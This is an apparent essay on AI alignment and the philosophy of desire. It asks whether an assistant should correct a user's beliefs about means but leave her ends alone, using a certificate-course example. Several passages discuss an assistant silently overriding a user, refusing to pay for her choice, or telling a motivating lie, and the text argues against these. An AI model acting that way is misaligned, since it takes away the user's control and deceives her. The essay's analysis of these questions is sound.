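# Correcting a Person's Beliefs About Means but Not Their Goals: A Stopping Rule for AI Assistants

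## An assistant, a person's wishes, and what it means to idealize them

An AI assistant is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and acts on them. It answers questions, drafts letters, books travel and, increasingly, works for hours without further instruction. To do this well, it needs to estimate what the person wants. Often the request is enough. But people also ask for things because of false beliefs, and an assistant with better information then has to choose between the request and the purpose behind it. That choice is part of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human wishes or values. It resembles an older disagreement in moral philosophy about whether a person's good lies in getting what she wants or what she would want if she knew more.

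Suppose Dana asks her assistant to enroll her in a certificate course. She isn't particularly interested in the course, but she wants a job as a data analyst and thinks the certificate will get her one. The assistant has good evidence that it won't. It could enroll her as she asked, or tell her what it knows about the certificate. It could also go further and ask whether data analysis is a sensible career for her to want. Telling her about the certificate looks like ordinary good service, while questioning her choice of career looks presumptuous, at least if she hasn't invited it. The principle that separates the two is surprisingly hard to state.

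### Trying to do what someone wants

In 2018 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, deliberately defined alignment narrowly. He called an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. Researchers now usually call this intent alignment, because it concerns what the system is trying to do, not how well it succeeds.

In Christiano's example, an AI believes that its operator, H, likes apples, so it buys some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano still counts the AI as aligned because it was trying to do what H wants and was only wrong about what that was. He means "what H wants" *de dicto*, as a description that covers whatever H turns out to want, rather than *de re*, as a reference to the particular thing H wants, in this case oranges. On this view, learning more about H makes an assistant better but not more aligned.

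By this definition, an assistant that enrolls Dana because it shares her mistake about the certificate is aligned but badly informed. An assistant that knows the certificate is useless and enrolls her without a word is much harder to classify, because the answer depends on what Dana "wants", which the definition does not settle. Christiano called the phrase "what H wants" "even more problematic than 'trying'" and made clarifying it part of the alignment problem. In the discussion that followed, he explained that by "want" he meant some idealized version of a person's wishes, which he found hard to define. He also pointed out that we already idealize a little in everyday speech, since we say that a helper made a mistake if he failed to mention something that would have completely changed our minds about what we wanted. That seems right, though it leaves open how much idealizing counts as "a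 little".

Many people who write about alignment mean something else by the term. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals: that a system should do what we want, that AI should not create or worsen harmful social trends, and that powerful AI should not pursue outcomes hostile to human beings. These ideals can conflict. A model that makes fewer false statements spreads less misinformation, but it is also more competent, which worries researchers whose main fear is an AI takeover. Dana's case is a simple instance of the first ideal, with one assistant and one principal (the person on whose behalf the assistant acts).

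### Ends, means and the beliefs that join them

An *end*, or final goal, is something a person wants for its own sake. A *means* is something she wants or does because she thinks it will bring about something else she wants. A *means-end belief* is a belief about how likely an action is to bring about a goal and what its downsides are. A *derived goal* is a goal a person holds because of another goal. For example, Dana wants the certificate because she wants the job. Presumably she wants the job for a further reason, such as money or interesting work, so treating the job as her end is a simplification, which matters only when someone asks what the job is for.

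Philosophers find it easy to explain how derived goals arise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, a person who wants one thing and reasons that another would make it more likely comes to want the second thing too. If she is rational, the new desire is stronger the more she wants the first thing and the more useful the second seems for getting it. This account implies that a derived goal should fade once the person loses the belief behind it. If Dana becomes convinced that employers ignore the certificate, she should stop wanting to take the course but still want the job as much as before. This asymmetry accounts for much of the appeal of treating means and ends differently.

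However, people often want something both for its own sake and as a means to something else. The encyclopedia's example is a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. Dana might likewise turn out to enjoy statistics.

An assistant cannot tell from a choice alone which kind of goal lies behind it. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an assistant watching a woman named Alice pick vegetables over ice cream. She might make the same choice because she likes vegetables better or because she dislikes them but eats them for her health. In the second case, a helpful assistant would look for a healthier ice cream.

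Mistaking means for goals can lead to very bad results. Many AI systems learn a numerical score, called a reward function, from human choices. People choose partly based on what they expect to happen later, so the learned score tends to reward means as well as goals. Marklund and colleagues studied the effect in a simple world with three states: a common state worth nothing, a stepping stone that loses one point, and a goal worth many points. The goal can be reached only from the stepping stone, and anyone who reaches it then returns to the common state for a long time. They proved that if the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough, a learned score that rewards means even slightly will rate staying on the stepping stone forever as the best choice. Doing so actually loses one point at every step, which is the worst possible outcome in that world.

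Their theorem covers only this toy world, and they say their formal definition of the mix-up is probably too strict for real settings. But something similar has happened in practice. In an earlier experiment they describe, an agent was trained with a learned reward function to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It had to use a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The equivalent for Dana would be an assistant that keeps signing her up for courses.

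### Six things an assistant might serve

"What the person wants" may mean several things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Iason Gabriel, 2020) lists six possibilities, and writers on assistants still use this list. The right-hand column of the table applies each one to Dana.

| What the assistant serves | What it does, in Gabriel's scheme | What that might mean for Dana |
|---|---|---|
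| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | It enrolls her in exactly the course she typed, even if she mistyped the name |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | It enrolls her in the course she had in mind |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behavior shows she prefers | If she drops every course within a week, it concludes that she doesn't want one |
| Informed preferences | What she would want it to do if she were rational and informed | It acts as she would ask if she knew what the certificate was worth and reasoned well from that |
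| Interests or well-being | What is best for her, objectively speaking | It steers her toward whatever would make her life go well, analyst or not |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | It helps her only in ways that the relevant moral principles allow |

Gabriel finds a fault with each option on the list before moving to the next. Literal obedience is the error in the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. An assistant that understands intentions avoids this problem, but intentions can be irrational or misinformed, as Dana's is. Revealed preferences, an idea from economics, are inferred from what people choose instead of what they say. Gabriel doubts that this makes them more reliable, because many different sets of preferences would explain the same behavior, and observed choices provide little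 information about rare situations such as emergencies. People also choose things that harm them, for example out of ignorance or addiction, and some want to hurt others. People who have lived with deprivation may learn to want less than they otherwise would.

The practical part of this complaint still applies. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats Gabriel's list and observes that existing methods still rely heavily on human preferences, for instance by giving users what their clicks suggest they want. But a user's click on something is only weak evidence that it did them any good.

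Informed preferences seem like the natural fix, but they require the assistant to correct what it observes about the person rather than just report it. Some troubling wishes would also survive the correction. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that someone can be fully informed and reason well about means while pursuing any end at all, including a self-destructive one. Other philosophers hold a stronger notion of rationality, under which a person who devotes her life to counting blades of grass is irrational however much she knows. Gabriel sets that notion aside because nobody agrees on which ends it requires, and turns to objective interests. These are also inadequate, because stealing may be in my interest without my being entitled to steal. He therefore ends with values, and with the awkward question of whose values they should be.

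For the items on the list up to and including informed preferences, the assistant takes its direction from the person and tries to correct errors along the way. Interests and values introduce a standard that the person may never have accepted. Gabriel's fourth item also combines two corrections, one to a person's information and one to their reasoning. Dana could know every relevant fact about the certificate and still draw a foolish conclusion. The phrase "rational and informed" does not address whether an assistant may correct her information without also correcting her reasoning.

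Some researchers would drop the list's focus on preferences altogether. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a general-purpose assistant should follow the norms of a good assistant, which the people affected would have to negotiate and agree on. That changes the target, but Dana's case still needs an answer, because any serious set of norms for assistants has to cover what a good one does when its principal is mistaken.

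### From Fred's request to a better Fred

To *idealize* a person's wishes is to replace what she wants with what she would want if she were improved in some respect, such as being better informed or more consistent. A case from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) shows how easily one improvement leads to the next. Fred wants a diamond. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his words but leave him without the diamond, and few people would object to saying that Fred really wants box B.

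Now suppose Fred wants a banana and has designed an elaborate system of ropes and sticks to reach it. He isn't missing any facts, but with another week's thought he would see and prefer a much simpler method. If supplying the fact about the boxes was helpful, supplying the week's thought seems just as helpful.

Then suppose that Fred decides to kill a man named Steve. He says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped, but this is a rationalization of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to be free of it. If he felt less hatred, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense, and it is hard to disagree. But the idealization that began by giving Fred one more fact now has the assistant taking direction from a man with different feelings, whom the actual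 Fred might not recognize or like.

Yudkowsky was aware of this and proposed a rough measure of it, which he called distance. An idealized wish is at a short distance if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it. It is at a medium distance if the person would agree only after extended education and argument, and at a long distance if the present person would find it incomprehensible. The wish for box B is at a short distance, and the wish to spare Steve is at a medium distance.

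He was writing about a superintelligent machine acting for all of humanity, which is very different from course enrollment. For one human helping another, he recommended going no further than the friend would readily agree to, because we are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of meddling in their lives "for their own good". He did not think this limit was enough for a very powerful machine. A genie that warns Fred about a deadly wish, then grants it because Fred insists, has not helped him. Dana's assistant is surely closer to the human helper than to the genie, at least while the stakes are a course fee and some wasted evenings.

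Moral philosophers have revised the desire theory of well-being in much the same steps. The simplest version holds that a person is better off to the extent that she gets what she currently wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the counterexample of an angry adolescent who, forbidden to go to a nightclub, wants to shoot himself to spite his mother. A second version therefore considers desires about one's life as a whole. But an orphan raised as a monk might choose to remain one because he has no idea what life outside the monastery is like, so a third version considers what he would want if he knew the facts. The last example is a brilliant mathematician, fully informed, whose overriding desire is to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is the best life for her, while others conclude from the case that no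 theory based on desire can be right.

The encyclopedia adds a caution that applies to assistants too. Suppose a fully informed Dana would want to be a baker, but the actual Dana has no such wish. Setting her up in a bakery would satisfy no desire she has.

Current work still shows pressure to idealize people's wishes. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that developers should deliberately keep some common human preferences out of AI systems. It suggests that asking people what they would prefer if a given belief turned out to be false improves on ordinary feedback, but only partially, because their existing assumptions still affect their answers. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences come in layers, from passing wishes to long-term commitments, and that it is unclear which layer an AI should treat as authoritative. Dealing with an AI also helps shape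 those preferences, so a system can win a person's agreement by changing what she wants.

So an assistant that may choose its own level of idealization can justify almost any intervention by appealing to an improved Dana, who is not available to contradict it. An assistant that may not idealize at all hands Fred an empty box. A *stopping rule*, which limits how far idealization may go, is meant to avoid both problems. This report examines the *means-end rule*, under which an assistant corrects a person's false means-end beliefs and leaves their ends as they are. The assistant would tell Dana the truth about her certificate and leave her ambition alone. Critics reply that the reason for correcting her factual beliefs is also a reason for correcting her biases, then her inconsistencies, and so on, because bad reasoning can lose her the job just as surely as bad information can.

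## The rule: correct beliefs about means, leave ends alone

The means-end rule is easiest to state in the notation economists use for choices under uncertainty. Suppose a person can take any of several actions, each of which may lead to several outcomes. Her *utility* u(o) is a number that measures how much she wants outcome o, and p(o | a) is the probability she gives to o if she takes action a. What the action seems worth to her is then a weighted average over all the outcomes:

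V(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

An assistant following the means-end rule keeps u as it is. It replaces p with p*, the most accurate probabilities it can get, and calculates the average again:

V*(a) = Σ p*(o | a) × u(o)

Under the rule, the best action for her is the one with the highest V*, which combines her goals with the forecasts of whoever forecasts best.

Suppose a job as a data analyst is worth $20,000 to Dana. The certificate course costs $4,000, and she thinks it would give her an 80% chance of getting the job. She could instead spend $500 on a portfolio website of her own analyses, but she thinks that would give her only a 30% chance. The course therefore seems to be worth 0.8 × $20,000 − $4,000, or $12,000. The table compares her estimates with the accurate ones.

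| Option | Cost | Chance of the job, as Dana sees it | Value to her on that belief | Accurate chance | Value to her on the accurate chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course | $4,000 | 80% | $12,000 | 20% | $0 |
| Portfolio | $500 | 30% | $5,500 | 50% | $9,500 |

With accurate chances, the course is worth no more to her than doing nothing, and the portfolio is clearly better. The advice has changed, though she still values the job at $20,000.

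Her mistake about the course matters more than her mistake about the portfolio. The course costs $3,500 more, so it is the better choice only if it raises her chance of getting the job by at least 17.5 percentage points more than the portfolio does. If the assistant told her only that portfolios work half the time, she would still take the course, because its expected net value would be $12,000, against $9,500 for the portfolio. She would switch if it told her only that the course works one time in five. If the assistant can correct just one mistake, it should correct the one about the course.

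Dana no longer has a reason to take the course, but taking it was only a derived goal. The promise to leave her goals alone covers only what she wants for its own sake.

The formula also corrects slightly more than beliefs about means, which gives the rule's critics something to object to. Suppose Dana already knows the accurate chances and picks the course anyway, because she multiplied badly or lost her nerve about building a website. She has no false belief about what either option would lead to, so the assistant has nothing to correct. But the formula selects the portfolio, because it replaces her way of choosing as well as her forecasts.

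### Telling, advising and acting

The assistant could use its better forecasts to tell Dana the accurate chances and let her decide. It could advise her to build the portfolio. Or it could start building the portfolio and leave her unenrolled without telling her. Read literally, the instruction to choose the action with the highest V* means doing the last of these, which people are also most likely to resent.

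To tell Dana the chances, the assistant needs to know only about courses and portfolios, because she decides for herself how much each outcome is worth. To advise her, it must also estimate how much she wants the job and how much the money matters to her. If it acts silently, nobody checks those estimates. Suppose Dana would enjoy studying statistics so much that she would pay $10,000 for the pleasure alone. The course would then be worth $10,000 to her even at the accurate chances, which is $500 more than the portfolio. An assistant that didn't know this would do no harm by telling her the facts, because she would still enroll, but it would make the wrong choice if it acted without telling her.

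Silent correction is sometimes acceptable. When Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, handing him box B seems fine. He plainly wants the diamond, he is certainly wrong about which box it is in, and he will see what happened as soon as he opens the box. Little of this holds for Dana. Her reasons may be mixed, the chances are only estimates, and she might not discover for weeks that she was never enrolled.

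The formula ranks Dana's options but doesn't determine how much an assistant may do based on that ranking. The easiest reading to defend is the most modest one, that the assistant should inform her and give advice if she wants it.

### Hume on unreasonable passions

The idea that a wish can be mistaken only through a belief goes back at least to the eighteenth century. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume rejects the common view that reason and passion compete to control a person's conduct. He argues that a passion, by which he means a desire or an emotion, does not represent anything. An angry man is no more making a claim about the world than a man who is thirsty or more than five feet tall, so his anger can't be true or false, and reason can't contradict it.

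Hume accepts only two senses in which a passion can be called unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, as when someone hears the cat and lies awake fearing a burglar. Or a person acting on it may choose "means insufficient for the designed end" because he has misjudged causes and effects, as Dana has. Even then, Hume adds, only the judgment is unreasonable, strictly speaking, so in the notation above the error is always in p and never in u.

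When a passion involves neither kind of error, Hume thinks the understanding can neither justify nor condemn it. In his famous example, a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not going against reason. Hume adds that it is no more contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is the lesser good, and this less famous remark matters more for an assistant. Someone who knows she would be better off saving her money but prefers to spend it has made no error that Hume recognizes, and an assistant following the means-end rule has nothing to correct.

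Hume also says that a desire can end when someone corrects the belief behind it. In his example, he longs for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, but "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases". Likewise, if he wants to do something only because he thinks it will bring about something else, he becomes indifferent to it once he learns that it won't. He thought passions give way to such discoveries without any opposition, which seems optimistic.

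Philosophers call the general view behind the means-end rule *instrumentalism*. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines it as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends cannot. Many writers call this view "Humean", but Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, argues that the label is wrong because Hume's own view was more extreme. Instrumentalists think that reasoning about means can require a person to want something, whereas on Millgram's reading, Hume denied that any reasoning can do that.

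Millgram adapts the fruit example to show the difference. Suppose he wants a persimmon and plans a trip to the corner market, then learns that the market has no ripe ones. Like most people, he will probably lose interest in going. But if he still wanted to go, Hume would have no grounds for calling him irrational. The wish usually fades because people happen to be built that way. This reading fits Hume's wording well, especially his insistence that only the judgment is unreasonable.

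If Millgram is right, Hume supports less of the means-end rule than people tend to assume. Hume, like the rule, locates Dana's error in her forecast, and he also predicts that she will lose interest in the course when she hears the truth. But he gives no reason to think that the corrected ranking has any authority over her, or that an assistant ought to act on it, so defenders of the rule will need their own arguments. Millgram remarks that arguments for instrumentalism are hard to come by, and that philosophers notice this less because they assume Hume has already supplied them.

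### Williams and the bottle of petrol

In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams (1979) considered a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. Does he have a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it? One point in favor of yes is that, if he drinks it, his desire and his belief explain his action just as they would explain a sensible one. Still, it is very odd to say that he has a reason to drink petrol. Williams concluded that the man only thinks he has a reason.

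Williams was defending a general account of reasons for action. He called everything that can move a person to act her "subjective motivational set", or S. It includes her desires, her loyalties, her patterns of emotional reaction and the projects she is committed to. On his account, a person has a reason to do something only if some element of S supports doing it. He called such reasons *internal*.

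He then added that a desire gives a person no reason for an action if the desire exists only because of a false belief, or if she is wrong to think the action would help satisfy it. The petrol case illustrates both conditions. The man wants to drink what is in the bottle only because he thinks it is gin. His desire for gin involves no mistake, but drinking from the bottle won't satisfy it.

The half about false beliefs in an action's usefulness corresponds to replacing p with p*. The half about desires that depend on false beliefs has no counterpart in the formula, and an assistant that neglects it can make serious mistakes. Suppose it records "drinks what is in this bottle" as an outcome the man values. Better forecasts will not help him then, because pouring from the bottle is an excellent way to achieve that outcome. The formula gives sensible answers only if u contains just what the person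 wants for its own sake. In Dana's case, u should include "is enrolled in the course" only if she would want that without the job.

Williams also thought that a person can have a reason without knowing it, because she is ignorant of some fact. He limited this to facts whose relevance to her actions is "fairly close and immediate". If the fact is more remote, we say only that she would have a reason if she knew it. The formula has no such limit. Suppose the assistant knows that a hospital two hundred miles away is about to hire forty analysts. That fact goes into p* and may change which action comes out best, although Dana has never heard of the hospital. The difference hardly matters if the assistant tells her about the jobs, but if it acts without telling her, it acts on a reason that Williams might say she doesn't yet have.

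Williams thought that deliberation involves much more than finding causal means to fixed ends, so he supports the means-end rule less than he has seemed to so far. In his view, merely discovering that an action would cause a desired result is not itself practical reasoning. A clearer example of practical reasoning is working out which way of getting something would be cheapest or most pleasant. The formula covers this case because u already includes each option's cost and pleasantness.

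His other examples are harder to fit in. A person may work out that she can satisfy two desires by acting on one before the other, which gives her a new plan to consider. If no plan will satisfy both, she may have to decide which matters more to her, and until she does, u has no definite value for the assistant to preserve. Or she may want an entertaining evening and have to decide what would count as one. That decision makes her goal more specific, whereas a forecast only tells her how to reach it.

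Imagination can change the goal itself. Williams observed that someone may want a thing only because she hasn't pictured clearly enough what it would be like. When she does, alone or with other people's encouragement, she may stop wanting it or come to want something new. "We should not, then, think of S as statically given," he wrote. Dana might picture a day spent fixing date formats in somebody else's spreadsheet and find that she no longer wants to be an analyst, even though her forecast about getting the job hasn't changed. For Williams, this is as legitimate a result of deliberation as discovering that the certificate is useless.

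Michael Smith, in *A Puzzle about Internal Reasons*, notes that Williams's official account gives separate roles to knowledge and imagination. On that account, a person who deliberated correctly would want what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and imagined the result fully and accurately. The means-end rule adopts only part of the knowledge requirement. Anyone who cites the petrol case to support the rule is therefore relying on part of a theory that, taken whole, goes further than the rule does.

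This doesn't refute the rule, since Williams was explaining what it is for a person to have a reason, not what a helper should do about it. An assistant's designer could accept his whole account and still decide to leave the imagining to Dana. But that decision would need its own justification, which the petrol case doesn't provide.

### Four kinds of false belief

The rule covers only some of the mistaken beliefs that are relevant to a person's goals. The table sorts the main kinds.

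| What the false belief is about | How Dana might hold it | Does the rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| What an action will cause | She thinks that the certificate will get her hired | Yes |
| What a thing is | She applies for an "analyst" post that is really telephone sales | Yes |
| What achieving the end would be like | She thinks that analysts spend their days making discoveries | Only if she wants the job for the sake of such days |
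| What is worth wanting | She thinks that a prestigious career matters more than anything else | No |

The rule also covers mistakes about what a thing is, provided that the assistant has described the goal properly. Someone who thinks petrol is gin wrongly predicts that pouring from the bottle will make a gin and tonic, just as Dana wrongly predicts that the sales post will make her an analyst. An assistant can correct either belief without changing what the person wants.

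Mistakes about what achieving a goal would be like are the hardest to classify as mistakes about means or ends. Hume's fruit is a simple case if he wanted an excellent taste, because eating the fruit was then a means to that. Similarly, if Dana wants the job because she expects to enjoy the work, her belief about the work is a means-end belief. The assistant may correct it, and the $20,000 falls accordingly. But if she wants to be an analyst for its own sake, the $20,000 is part of u and doesn't change. The assistant may still tell her what analysts do all day, as it might tell her anything else relevant and true, but the rule forbids it to lower the value of the job on her behalf because it predicts that she would be disappointed.

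How much the rule permits depends on what counts as an end, and some definitions would make it far more permissive. Fehige suggests that something is dear to a person if she would be pleased when she imagined it fully and vividly, under conditions such as being sober, awake and undisturbed by other thoughts. If a full and vivid picture of the job would dismay Dana, then by this definition it was never dear to her, and the assistant could override her stated ambition while maintaining that it had left her ends alone. Fehige's definition may be a good account of what matters to people, but as part of a stopping rule it permits most of what the rule was supposed to prevent. The stricter definition, by which an end is whatever she now wants for its own sake, avoids this problem, although it leaves some poorly imagined ambitions uncorrected.

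Williams discusses beliefs about what is worth wanting through a story by Henry James, in which Owen Wingrave's family tell him that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life. His family would not withdraw the claim if they learned that nothing in his S could lead him to enlist, so they must mean an *external* reason, one that is supposed to hold whatever he cares about.

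Williams concluded that claims about external reasons are very probably all false. He argued that a reason must be able to explain why somebody acts, and that only something that motivates a person can explain what she does intentionally. An external reason could therefore explain Owen's enlisting only if he came to believe his family's claim through correct reasoning and gained a new motive by doing so. But correct reasoning has to start from some motive he already has. If sound deliberation did lead from one of his present motives to enlisting, he would have had an internal reason from the beginning.

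The means-end rule doesn't require anyone to accept this argument. Even if Owen is mistaken about what is worth wanting, an assistant following the rule would not correct him. Someone persuaded by Williams gives up nothing by accepting this, because they don't think there is a mistake to correct. But someone who thinks there are facts about what is worth wanting will see the rule as a real restriction, and may ask why an assistant should share what it knows about certificates but not what it knows about how to live.

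Williams gives another example, in which it is more tempting to break the rule. A man needs medicine but denies, consistently and persuasively, that he has any interest in his health. If his denial doesn't depend on a false belief, and deliberating from his existing motives wouldn't change it, Williams thinks the man has no internal reason to take the medicine. But he adds that we seldom know these conditions hold. When we insist that such a man has a reason, we may well be thinking that at some level he must want to be well. An assistant might think so too, and add good health to its estimate of what he wants. It would then appear to follow the rule while giving him an end it had chosen itself.

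### Short-term preferences-on-reflection

In alignment research, the nearest idea to the means-end rule goes by the clumsy name of *short-term preferences-on-reflection*. These are a person's preferences about what happens in the near future, as they would be if she had a long time to think. A game-playing program such as AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, provides a good illustration. In a loose sense its long-term preference is to win. Its short-term preference is the move that its neural network rates highest at first glance. Its short-term preference on reflection is the move it selects after searching through a very large number of possible continuations. With a perfect search, it would rank its moves by

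P(I win the game | I make this move)

This is a special case of V* in which winning has a utility of 1 and every other result has a utility of 0, so the weighted average is the accurate probability of winning. A shorter search gives a rougher estimate of that probability, so reflection comes in degrees. Dana's request to enroll in the course is like the move chosen at first glance, and the portfolio is like the move chosen after a search.

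A chess program is an unusually convenient example, though, because searching never changes its aim, whereas a person's aim can change as they think. A woman playing chess with her nephew might start by looking for the best move and then decide, after some thought, that she would rather he won.

Paul Christiano introduced the phrase "short-term preferences" in a discussion about how powerful AI systems could help people keep influence over the future. In the comments on his post *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Wei Dai pointed out that human users make many mistakes, and that an AI that respected those mistakes would do worse than one that pursued the users' real goals. He also suspected Christiano of using the phrase in two ways. In arguments about safety, it seemed to mean narrow requests, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday, but in arguments about competing with other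 AI systems, it seemed to include goals as broad as acquiring influence that the user could later put to any purpose.

Christiano answered that he meant preferences-on-reflection, and that he usually used "preference" to mean "preference-on-idealized-reflection". He argued that people want to remain in control of their situation but often can't tell whether they are, so an AI can't serve that wish by relying on their present judgment.

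A commenter using the name riceissa listed six ways in which a preference might be "short" or "long", including how far into the future it looks, how much the person has reflected, and whether the person could understand the AI's reasons, and asked which ones Christiano meant. Christiano replied that "short" referred to preferences about the near future and about the next action, as opposed to some open-ended goal. It did not refer to the amount of reflection, which he wanted to be long. "Short-term" is therefore easy to misread as a limit on how far an AI may improve on a person's wishes, when it limits only what those wishes are about.

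He also did not restrict reflection to beliefs about means. He warned that reflection might fail to capture someone's "actual preferences", for example if it produced a selfish person whose values were opposed to those of the present person. Correcting forecasts while holding u fixed could never produce such a person, so the warning makes sense only if reflection can change ends.

The same commenter objected that the present user would often be unhappy with an AI that served her reflective self, since the two would disagree about many things. Christiano answered that he would prefer an AI that satisfied his actual preferences to any other. That is hard to dispute, but only because everything now depends on what "actual preferences" means, and he acknowledged that nobody has a definition to check an AI against. His older idea of narrow value learning, in which an AI corrects only errors that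 the person could recognize, is closer to the means-end rule. Applied to Dana, the chess formula becomes P(Dana gets the job | Dana takes the course), which leaves her ambition out of the discussion. Reflection in Christiano's sense might also lead her to the portfolio, or she might stop wanting to be an analyst.

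## Reasons for stopping at beliefs about means

Anyone who wants Dana's assistant to correct her forecasts but not her ambition has to explain why it should stop there. Hume and Williams help less than people expect, and Christiano's kind of reflection goes beyond correcting forecasts. The four remaining arguments for stopping there appeal to a person's authority over her ends, the chance of catching an assistant's errors, the danger of manipulation, and the claim that the rule already takes care of every wish that seemed to need improving. They draw much of their material from an older debate about paternalism, which has useful names for the options.

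### Means paternalism and ends paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, only because one believes it will be good for her. Lying to her counts as interference, and so does withholding information she has a right to. By this definition, an assistant treats Dana paternalistically if it quietly fails to enroll her, but not if it tells her the certificate probably won't get her a job, because she can still enroll and now knows more than she did.

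In Dworkin's terms, a weak paternalist thinks we may interfere with the means a person chooses if they are likely to defeat her own ends. A strong paternalist thinks her ends may also be mistaken, and that we may sometimes stop her from achieving them. Suppose a man is about to jump out of a window. A weak paternalist may hold him back if he believes he will float gently to the ground, but only a strong paternalist may do so if he is jumping because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous.

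Other writers use the plainer names *means paternalism* and *ends paternalism*. *Paternalism Revisited* (Engelen, 2018) reviews two books that rely on this distinction, one by Julian Le Grand and Bill New and the other by Cass Sunstein. Both books recommend that governments correct people's means and leave their ends alone.

Le Grand and New's proposals go further than the means-end rule, however. They would let a government compensate for weak willpower and limited imagination as well as for errors about probability. They want to help a smoker who knows exactly what cigarettes are doing to her but can't stop, even though she has no false means-end belief. An argument for means paternalism is therefore not necessarily an argument for the means-end rule.

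### What to correct and how to correct it

The distinction between means and ends concerns what an assistant may correct. Dana's case shows that how forcefully it may do so is a separate question.

| How the assistant acts | To correct a belief about means | To correct an end |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | It tells Dana that the course would give her a one-in-five chance of the job | It tells her that data analysis is a poor thing to want |
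| Nudging | It lists the portfolio first and the course last | It fills her news page with stories about happy bakers |
| Forcing | It refuses to pay the course fee | It refuses to send her applications for analyst jobs |

On its own, the means-end rule permits everything in the middle column and nothing in the right-hand one. It lets Dana's assistant block a payment but not give a rude opinion about her career, even though she would probably prefer the opinion, so it needs a companion rule about methods.

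Satellite navigation combines the two kinds of restraint. The driver enters a destination and the device proposes a route. If she ignores it, the device works out another, without suggesting a different town or taking control of the car. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein includes a GPS in his list of nudges. He uses "nudge" to mean a way of presenting choices that predictably changes what people do without removing any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. If the car locked the steering and drove the best route to the town she chose, her ends would still be respected, but this would not be a nudge because she could no longer take another route.

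In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly argues that the state may force people to avoid choices that defeat their own goals, for instance by banning cigarettes, but she doesn't want it to choose their goals for them. She thinks that most deeply held goals are fairly stable, whereas choices of means vary with how the options are presented. Sunstein (2013), in *The Storrs Lectures*, usually prefers warnings, disclosure and default settings, because people differ and officials make mistakes, though he accepts that a mandate is sometimes justified. He and Conly largely agree about what to correct but disagree about how to correct it.

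Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, want developers to train an AI assistant for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, and to treat accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as limits on how it does so. The user's goal determines what counts as success. Educational advice, for example, could aim at higher earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, and they don't want the assistant's designers to choose among these. They would still have the assistant refuse some goals, such as arranging a bribe, so they don't defend the means-end rule as it stands.

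Proponents of the rule argue that honesty has to be a limit because lying to people for their benefit often works. People who overestimate their prospects, for example, try harder. If developers graded a system only on results, it would learn to exaggerate a treatment's benefits so that patients kept taking it, or to leave out facts so that someone gave up a doomed business plan.

The same thing can happen with Dana's portfolio. Suppose that telling her it had a 90% chance of success would make her work harder and raise the real chance from 50% to 60%. Ignoring the cost of the extra effort, the portfolio would then be worth 0.6 × $20,000 − $500, or $11,500, up from $9,500. The lie is worth $2,000 by her own goals, and an assistant that simply chose the action with the highest V* would tell it. Kazeev and Phan rule it out however much she would gain. They regard it as the mirror image of flattery,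 which deceives people to win their approval rather than to improve their results. An assistant whose job is to correct false means-end beliefs couldn't tell the lie either, because it would give Dana a new one. That is another reason to read the rule as an instruction about what to tell people.

### Authority over ends

The argument from authority has three premises:

1. What Dana wants for its own sake is up to her.
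2. Whether the certificate will get her a job is not up to her.
3. An assistant may correct a person only about things that are not up to her.

It follows that the assistant may correct her belief about the certificate but not her ambition.

One could reply that people have authority over their means too. Dworkin describes a Kantian view that adults have a right to make their own decisions, "however mistaken" those may be from some standpoint. He also quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that a man's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode". That seems to apply to how a man looks for work as much as to what work he looks for. The $4,000 belongs to Dana, and if she has the right to waste it, she has authority over her means as well as her ends.

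This reply is right that Dana has the authority to decide whether to take the course, but wrong to extend that authority to whether the course works, which is a question of fact. The assistant doesn't overrule her by telling her the accurate chance that it will work, but it does if it refuses to pay. Her authority therefore supports informing her about means but not forcing her.

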